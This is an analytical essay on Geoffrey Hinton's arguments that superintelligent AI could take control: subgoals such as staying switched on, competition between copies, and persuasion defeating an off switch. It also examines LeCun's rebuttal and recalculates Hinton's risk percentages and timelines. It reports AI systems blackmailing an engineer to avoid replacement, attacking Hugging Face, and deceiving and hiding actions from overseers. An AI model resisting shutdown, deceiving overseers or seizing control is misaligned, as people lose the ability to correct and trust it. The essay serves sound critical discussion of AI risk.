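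Hinton closed the Toronto talk by suggesting that chatbots may even have subjective experience, the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported. He thinks most people wrongly picture the mind as an inner theatre. He argues, in a passage the Digital Watch transcript gives in full, that a person who reports seeing little pink elephants is describing what the world would have to contain for their perception to be correct. He then imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that points in the wrong direction because there is a prism over the camera's lens. When the chatbot learns of the prism, it says that the object is straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" of it being off to one side. Hinton says it would be using the phrase exactly as people do. A vision scientist writing for the University of Bristol Business School recognised the way human participants talk in experiments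 on illusions, but did not go as far as calling the AI sentient. Correct use of the phrase is weak evidence of subjective experience, because a model trained on human writing would learn to use it whether or not it had any, and the addition example shows that models can be wrong about their own workings. The argument about control doesn't depend on chatbots having subjective experience, since a system can pursue a goal whether or not it feels anything.

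### Subgoals, competition and the off switch

An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, must be able to set subgoals. In a July 2025 interview that Digital Watch transcribed, Hinton gave the example of travelling from Switzerland to North America, which requires getting to an airport first. Some subgoals, such as gaining more control and staying switched on, help with almost any task. Hinton began to call the second a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself and said the system would simply work out that it should stay on. He told The Spectator in 2023 that even a baby in a highchair seeks control when it keeps dropping its spoon so that its mother has to pick it up.

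More recently, Hinton gave an example of how an innocent goal could go wrong, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But Hinton thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people just to get things done.

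The argument is weakest in the step from *some* control to a great deal of it. An agent that books flights benefits from access to a credit card, but it gains nothing from running the airline, and trying to would probably get it switched off. Seizing control makes sense mainly for a system with broad, long-lasting goals and a good chance of success. But companies want agents with broad goals, and the chance of success rises with intelligence.

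Hinton's second argument is about competition. He told The Spectator that if several AI systems could copy themselves, the one that made the most copies would win, and being nice to humans might not help it. Gardels recounts that at Oxford, Hinton applied this to resources, arguing that the system that grabs the most becomes the smartest, so competition favours aggressive systems. This selection only happens if systems control their own copying. At the moment, companies decide which models to run, and they copy the ones that customers pay for. So the argument better explains how a partial loss of control could get worse than how it would start.

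It is also in tension with the lecture's own abstract, which states that digital intelligences are immortal and did not evolve, and that this "should make them less susceptible to religion and wars". Hinton can reconcile the two by saying that the systems begin without the drives evolution gave people but could acquire them later by competing. The abstract's reassurance would then hold only until the competition begins. It may not hold even that long, because the models learn from the writing of people who did evolve. When Thompson asked what worried him most about current models, Hinton mentioned one that had resorted to blackmail and said it had learned this from text on the internet. In 2024 he had also told Thompson that he saw no reason "why you shouldn't get religious ones".

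Hinton argues that an off switch would not protect us from a superintelligence, because it could persuade people not to use it. At Queen's he pointed out that a person can invade the US Capitol without going there, by persuading others to do it, and he expects a superintelligence to be far more persuasive than any politician. At Oxford, Lofthouse heard him warn that "no one will turn it off". Persuasion has limits, since some people are stubborn and a well-designed switch needn't depend on one person. But by the time we needed the switch, a system might be running hospitals and power grids, and many people would then have good reasons of their own to leave it on.

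This argument rests on a general observation that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones. According to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), Hinton repeated it at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he compared human supervision of a superintelligence to asking a five-year-old to supervise an adult. The observation is suggestive evidence at best, because people choose how to train AI systems, while the animals that people dominate didn't design people. But people don't yet have a reliable way to train AI systems to have the goals they want.

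### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects the argument because he thinks intelligence doesn't imply ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did, and that in some species it favoured dominance too. AI systems didn't evolve this way, they argued, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They gave the example of female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies. According to The Decoder, LeCun has since argued that even among humans the smartest don't dominate, and that the smartest person in a company isn't automatically the boss.

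LeCun starts from the same premise as Hinton's abstract, that AI systems did not evolve. Hinton replies that they don't need a drive to dominate, because the goals people set are enough to give them a reason to seek control. A system whose only goal is to finish its task still has a reason to avoid being switched off. This answers the part of the objection about instincts. The examples of clever people who don't seek power are weaker evidence against Hinton's argument than they look, because people differ only modestly in intelligence and those who seek too much power meet many others of similar ability.

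LeCun also argued that current models can't do much harm, since they plan poorly and lack a model of the world, and that people would have to design bad intentions into them. Events have been unkind to both claims:

- In 2025, a language model in a simulated company tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.
- In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and hid what they had done from researchers, as Ma reports.
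- In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of them after it had added safeguards.
- Also in 2026, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude deceived people outside a British government safety evaluation and concealed its actions, as Field reports.

The cases support Hinton in that nobody had told these systems to deceive people, although the agents in the Hugging Face attack had been instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw. The cases show agents overriding people's wishes to complete a task or stay in operation, as the subgoal argument predicts, but none shows a system gathering power for the long term.

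### Interesting people and caring mothers

If superintelligent systems could take control, the remaining hope is that they would treat people well. In Toronto, Jennifer Nagel suggested that they might find people interesting. An advantage of this idea is that nobody has to build affection into a machine. She said people might not even need knowledge that the AI lacks, only "some way of looking at a problem" that it finds interesting. But copies of an AI that pool everything they learn may run out of things to learn from people.

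Hinton has looked for an answer in the one exception he knows to his rule about intelligence, a mother and her baby. In 2023 he brought it up only to dismiss it. He told The Spectator that evolution has wired the mother so that she can't stand the baby's crying, that she cares about its welfare, and that the two are much closer in intelligence than people and a superintelligence would be.

Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* reports that in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said that trying to keep humans dominant would fail and that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it genuinely cares about people. He developed the idea at Queen's in January 2026. He said technology executives imagine superintelligence as a brilliant assistant who takes orders, which he considers a fantasy. He argued that a system that cared like a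 mother would not want to rewrite its own values, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to stop caring about their children. He also said that people couldn't restrain a hostile superintelligence, so caring superintelligences would have to do it for them.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, called this the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and a baby has little of either. Her criticism is fair but limited. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but the mother decides where they live. Children also grow up, while the people in Hinton's analogy would always depend on AI. Hinton would presumably answer that people are going to lose control anyway, so it is better to lose it to something that loves them.

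Making AI systems care is the harder problem. Mothers care because of a long history of natural selection, which AI systems don't have. In 2024 Hinton told Thompson that one could make an empathetic model simply by training it on data that exhibits empathy. In November 2026 he was more cautious, warning that a system which gives answers people like isn't necessarily pursuing the goals they intended. Similarly, a model could sound caring without caring. Competition makes the problem worse, because if it favours systems that grab resources, the caring systems must also be the most powerful. In July 2025 Hinton called for international research institutes to work out how to make the most powerful systems benevolent.

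## Hinton's forecasts of superintelligence and takeover, 2023 to 2026

Steps 6 and 8 of the argument are forecasts, but the lecture's abstract gives no probability or date for either. Hinton's well-known percentages come from interviews, and at first he avoided giving any. *CBS Mornings* interviewed him in late March 2023, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023). When the interviewer asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, Hinton laughed, said it was somewhere between 0% and 100%, and settled on "not inconceivable". By November 2026 he was calling it a "significant chance", as Kennedy reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026).

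| Date | Occasion | Outcome | How likely | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *CBS Mornings* interview | AI wipes out humanity | "not inconceivable" | not stated |
| May 2023 | Interview with The Spectator | AI wipes out billions of people | 50%, on "sloppy" reasoning | not stated |
| October 2023 | The lecture in Toronto | AI systems take over | "My guess is that they will" | not stated |
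| February 2024 | Interview with the Financial Times before the Oxford lecture | AI wipes out humanity | 10% | 20 years |
| June 2024 | Question session with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | The "existential threat" | above 50% in his own view, 10–20% allowing for other people's | not stated |
| December 2024 | BBC radio interview | Human extinction | 10–20% | 30 years |
| July 2025 | Interview with Nicholas Thompson | A catastrophe for humanity | about 20%, a "gut feeling" | 20 years |
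| November 2026 | Interview with Kennedy for Channel 4 News | AI exterminates mankind | "significant chance" | not stated |

Only the Toronto guess comes from the lecture, and it makes takeover more likely than not.

### What each figure counts

Hinton can consistently expect an AI takeover and still put the chance of extinction at 10%, because people could survive a takeover. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave estimates that varied widely depending on the outcome. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chances of extinction and takeover at about 20% each.

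Hinton's 50% figure from May 2023 is barely a forecast. He told The Spectator that he didn't want to give a number. When the interviewer insisted, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, that anyone who faces two alternatives and understands very little should say 50%. This rule is unreliable because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. With three of them (AI kills everyone, AI takes over but lets people live, AI never takes over), the same reasoning gives extinction a probability of one third.

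In July 2025 the interviewer, Thompson, said he believed that Hinton's public estimate was a 20% risk of "something catastrophic" within two decades, and Hinton answered, "More or less, yes." Hinton had been comparing today's AI to a cute tiger cub, and within a minute the two men were discussing a 20% chance that the tiger would devour everybody, according to the Digital Watch transcript. They used the same number for a catastrophe and for the death of everyone, which are very different outcomes.

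News reports have made the figures even less clear. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes the 10–20% as a recent estimate of the chance that AI causes "societal collapse", although on the BBC in 2024 it referred to extinction. *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity* (Shaw, 2026) presents the range as part of a new interview. That interview ran in the Guardian on 13 October 2026, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) treats the range as something Hinton had said before. The range goes back at least to the METR session of June 2024. The headlines could easily give the impression that Hinton keeps issuing new warnings, when he is mostly repeating one estimate.

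### The rise of December 2024

The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) treated the BBC figure as an increase, presumably from the 10% Hinton gave that February. But the February figure covered 20 years, while the BBC figure, from December, covered 30.

One way to compare them is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of getting through n years safely is (1 − r)ⁿ. A total risk of P over n years therefore means

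r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The February figure works out at 0.53% a year, and the December range at 0.35% to 0.74% a year. If the February risk continued for 30 years, the total would be 14.6%, close to the middle of the December range. Hinton had also given METR a range of 10–20% six months earlier. When the BBC interviewer asked whether he had changed his estimate of one in ten, he said "not really" before giving the range.

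Still, a constant yearly risk is unrealistic. The danger Hinton describes comes from systems much smarter than people, so it should be low until such systems exist and high for some years afterwards. It should then fall, because people will by then have either found a safe way to live with superintelligence or failed to. A more sensible calculation multiplies the chance that superintelligence arrives in the period by the chance of catastrophe if it does. For example, a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years and a 20% chance of catastrophe after that give 10%. With a 75% chance of arrival within 30 years and the same 20% chance of catastrophe, the total is 15%, which is higher only because the longer period gives superintelligence more time to arrive.

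This calculation can also count against the Guardian's critics. If someone were sure that superintelligence would arrive within 20 years, looking ten years further would add almost nothing to their estimate of the risk, so a move from 10% to 15% would be a real increase. Hinton didn't say how he spread the risk over time, so the two figures don't show whether he had become more worried.

Hinton's July 2025 estimate of 20% looks more like a rise, because it covers 20 years, as his February 2024 estimate did. At a constant rate, it comes to 1.1% a year, about double the rate for February 2024. But he could have doubled his estimate without thinking superintelligence any more dangerous, just by going from giving it an even chance of arriving within 20 years to being nearly certain that it would.

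### From above 50% to 15%

At METR, Hinton said he thought the risk was above 50%, but didn't say so in public because other people thought it was lower. He considered 10–20% plausible after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

This is a weighted average, whether or not he worked it out as one. Suppose his own estimate is 50%, the others say 5%, and he gives his own view a weight of w. To reach 15%, he needs

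50w + 5(1 − w) = 15

which gives w = 10/45, or about 0.22. So he would be trusting himself a bit less than a quarter as much as he could. The answer depends on the method. Forecasters often average odds instead, by multiplying them. His odds are 1 to 1 and the others' are 1 to 19, and on that method he reaches 15% with a weight of about 0.41.

There is a good case for this sort of modesty, because other researchers know much of what Hinton knows, and if many of them think the risk is small, some probably have reasons he has missed. But the people he knows are not a random sample, and their opinions aren't independent, since they read the same papers and many work for the same few companies.

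The adjustment also makes his public number misleading to average with other people's. A reader who wants to give equal weight to Hinton and to someone who thinks the risk is close to zero might average 15% and 0% to get 7.5%. But Hinton has already lowered his figure to allow for the sceptics, so this counts them twice. Using Hinton's unadjusted estimate instead gives an average of at least 25%.

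### Dates for superintelligence

Hinton's predicted dates have changed more clearly than his probabilities. He told CBS in March 2023 that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. He now thought it might take 20 years or less, and he wouldn't completely rule out five. That May he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or longer. He told The Spectator that many people now expected it in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years", and in a social media post the same week he predicted five to 20 years himself, without much confidence.

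In July 2025 Hinton told Thompson that his "big fear" was that superintelligence would arrive in 2029, because the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted that long ago and it would be annoying if Kurzweil turned out to be exactly right. Hinton was partly joking, and Kurzweil's 2029 date is for AI that matches people, not AI far beyond them.

His statements in the autumn of 2026 all suggest that little time is left:

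- In September, after briefing senators, he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures, as Ma reports.
- In October he told the Guardian, "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to the alien beings that people are creating.
- At the Hinton Lectures in November he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to Field.
- Later that month, Kennedy reported his view that AI was close to recursive self-improvement, in which systems develop their own successors without human help.

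None of these statements quite gives a date for superintelligence. The one-year limit, for example, is a deadline for politicians, who would have to act well before the systems arrived. But these statements fit the early end of the range he gave in May 2023, which runs from May 2028 to May 2043. As of December 2026 that range has not begun, so the forecast can't have failed, and the progress of 2026 makes its early end look much more plausible than it did then. His forecast from before 2023, 30 to 50 years, would have put superintelligence in the 2050s at the earliest and now looks much less plausible.

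If superintelligence is closer, the chance of catastrophe within 20 years should rise, unless something else has improved. Hinton hasn't published a higher number. One possible explanation is that he has become slightly more optimistic in the past year or two that people could design AI systems that care about them, or that only answer questions, according to a machine-written profile accompanying the transcript of *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017) on CEOInterviews. Another possible explanation is that he never based the figure on a date. His percentages cover 20 or 30 years, and according to the same profile, he compares predictions more than a few years ahead to "looking into fog".

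### The radiologists

Hinton's best-known failed forecast dates from 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, because it could get far more experience. He makes a similar argument about digital learners in the lecture. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists.

He explained the mistake to Thompson in July 2025, saying he had meant only the reading of medical images, not the rest of the job, and had expected AI to interpret most images in about five years, with radiologists checking the results. He thought this was now happening and that his timing had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. Thompson worked out that this meant 2031. Hinton replied that after getting it so wrong once, he would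 be foolish to say the factor was exactly three.

The CEOInterviews profile gives a different, less kind explanation, attributing the error to Hinton's incomplete understanding of what radiologists do and to the elasticity of healthcare. When scans become cheaper or quicker to read, doctors order more of them, so radiologists can have as much work as before even if each scan takes them less time.

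The forecasts about superintelligence should be read differently depending on which explanation is right. If the main cause was cautious doctors, the lesson may not apply well to AI companies, because they compete with one another and start using their own models right away. But Hinton may also have mistaken skill at one task for skill at a whole job, and that mistake would affect these forecasts too. A system could be brilliant at mathematics and still be unable to run a power grid, let alone keep the world running without people.

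Hinton's record is a reason to widen his range of five to 20 years at both ends, because he has underestimated the pace of progress as well as overestimated it. He used to expect machines as capable as people to take decades longer than he now does, and the abilities of language models surprised him. There is therefore no good reason to multiply his range by three, which would give 2038 to 2083.

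### What other forecasters say

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 14.4% because some researchers gave very high figures. Hinton's public range is close to the mean, but his own estimate is more than ten times the median and covers much less than a century. At a constant rate, the median answer is about 0.05% a year, a tenth of the figure he gave the Financial Times. The researchers answered before AI agents attacked real companies and before AI systems proved famous conjectures, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think now.

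The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree by far more. In April 2024, LeCun, who thinks intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, put the risk below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio put it at about 20%. He based this on several estimates, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity at scale. Critics can dispute each of these estimates, but they have to guess at the reasoning behind Hinton's figure.

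Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, has made more alarming near-term forecasts than Hinton. At the Hinton Lectures he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Field reports. On a podcast a few days later he put the risk for the next year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He said he was speaking as a private citizen. His view changed partly because systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

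If a takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's two numbers imply a risk of about 30% once it exists. If the yearly risk in Hinton's 20% over 20 years is constant, Christiano's 10% for one year is nine times as high. The two estimates can still be compatible, because Hinton may think most of the danger lies in the next few years, and he and Thompson were discussing catastrophe while Christiano was discussing takeover.

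### "Not grounded on science"

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's 10% estimate on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. He said it was "not grounded on science" and wasn't scientific just because a scientist had made it, and added, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Scribner reports that Huang also called such predictions hurtful because they could scare young people away from college.

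Huang is right that the number isn't based on data or a model, and Hinton agrees. He told Thompson there was no good way to estimate any of these figures, and in August 2026 he told CNN that they amounted to a "wild guess". But *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), published two days before the podcast came out, quotes Huang as saying there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. Zero is a much stronger claim than 10% because it leaves no room for error. Huang has no better evidence for it, and at the time he ran the company that sells most AI chips.

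The criticism of Hinton's record is partly fair because of his prediction about radiologists, but the word "all" is wrong. Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work when most of his field thought they wouldn't. He told the Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to communicate with one another as science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said. The harm to students has no bearing on whether the risk is real.

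Hinton also said in that interview that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He argued that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing, and Constantin quotes him adding that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". The comparison works as a reply to Huang, because a passenger doesn't need a scientific estimate to stay off the bus and would make the same decision at 3% or 30%. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of safety research.

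But it is less helpful in deciding what else to do. Skipping a bus means losing very little, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean losing medical treatments that Hinton himself expects from it. Ma reports that, three weeks before the Guardian interview, Hinton told The Atlantic that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In November Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. A wild guess is not good enough for deciding how much to slow it and what to give up in doing so, because that depends on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 50%.

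A better objection than Huang's is that the percentages are almost impossible to check. If humanity is still here in 2045, that will neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 20%, and if it isn't, no one will be left to check. Hinton's dates are easier to test, because he will have been wrong if no AI system is smarter than people by May 2043.
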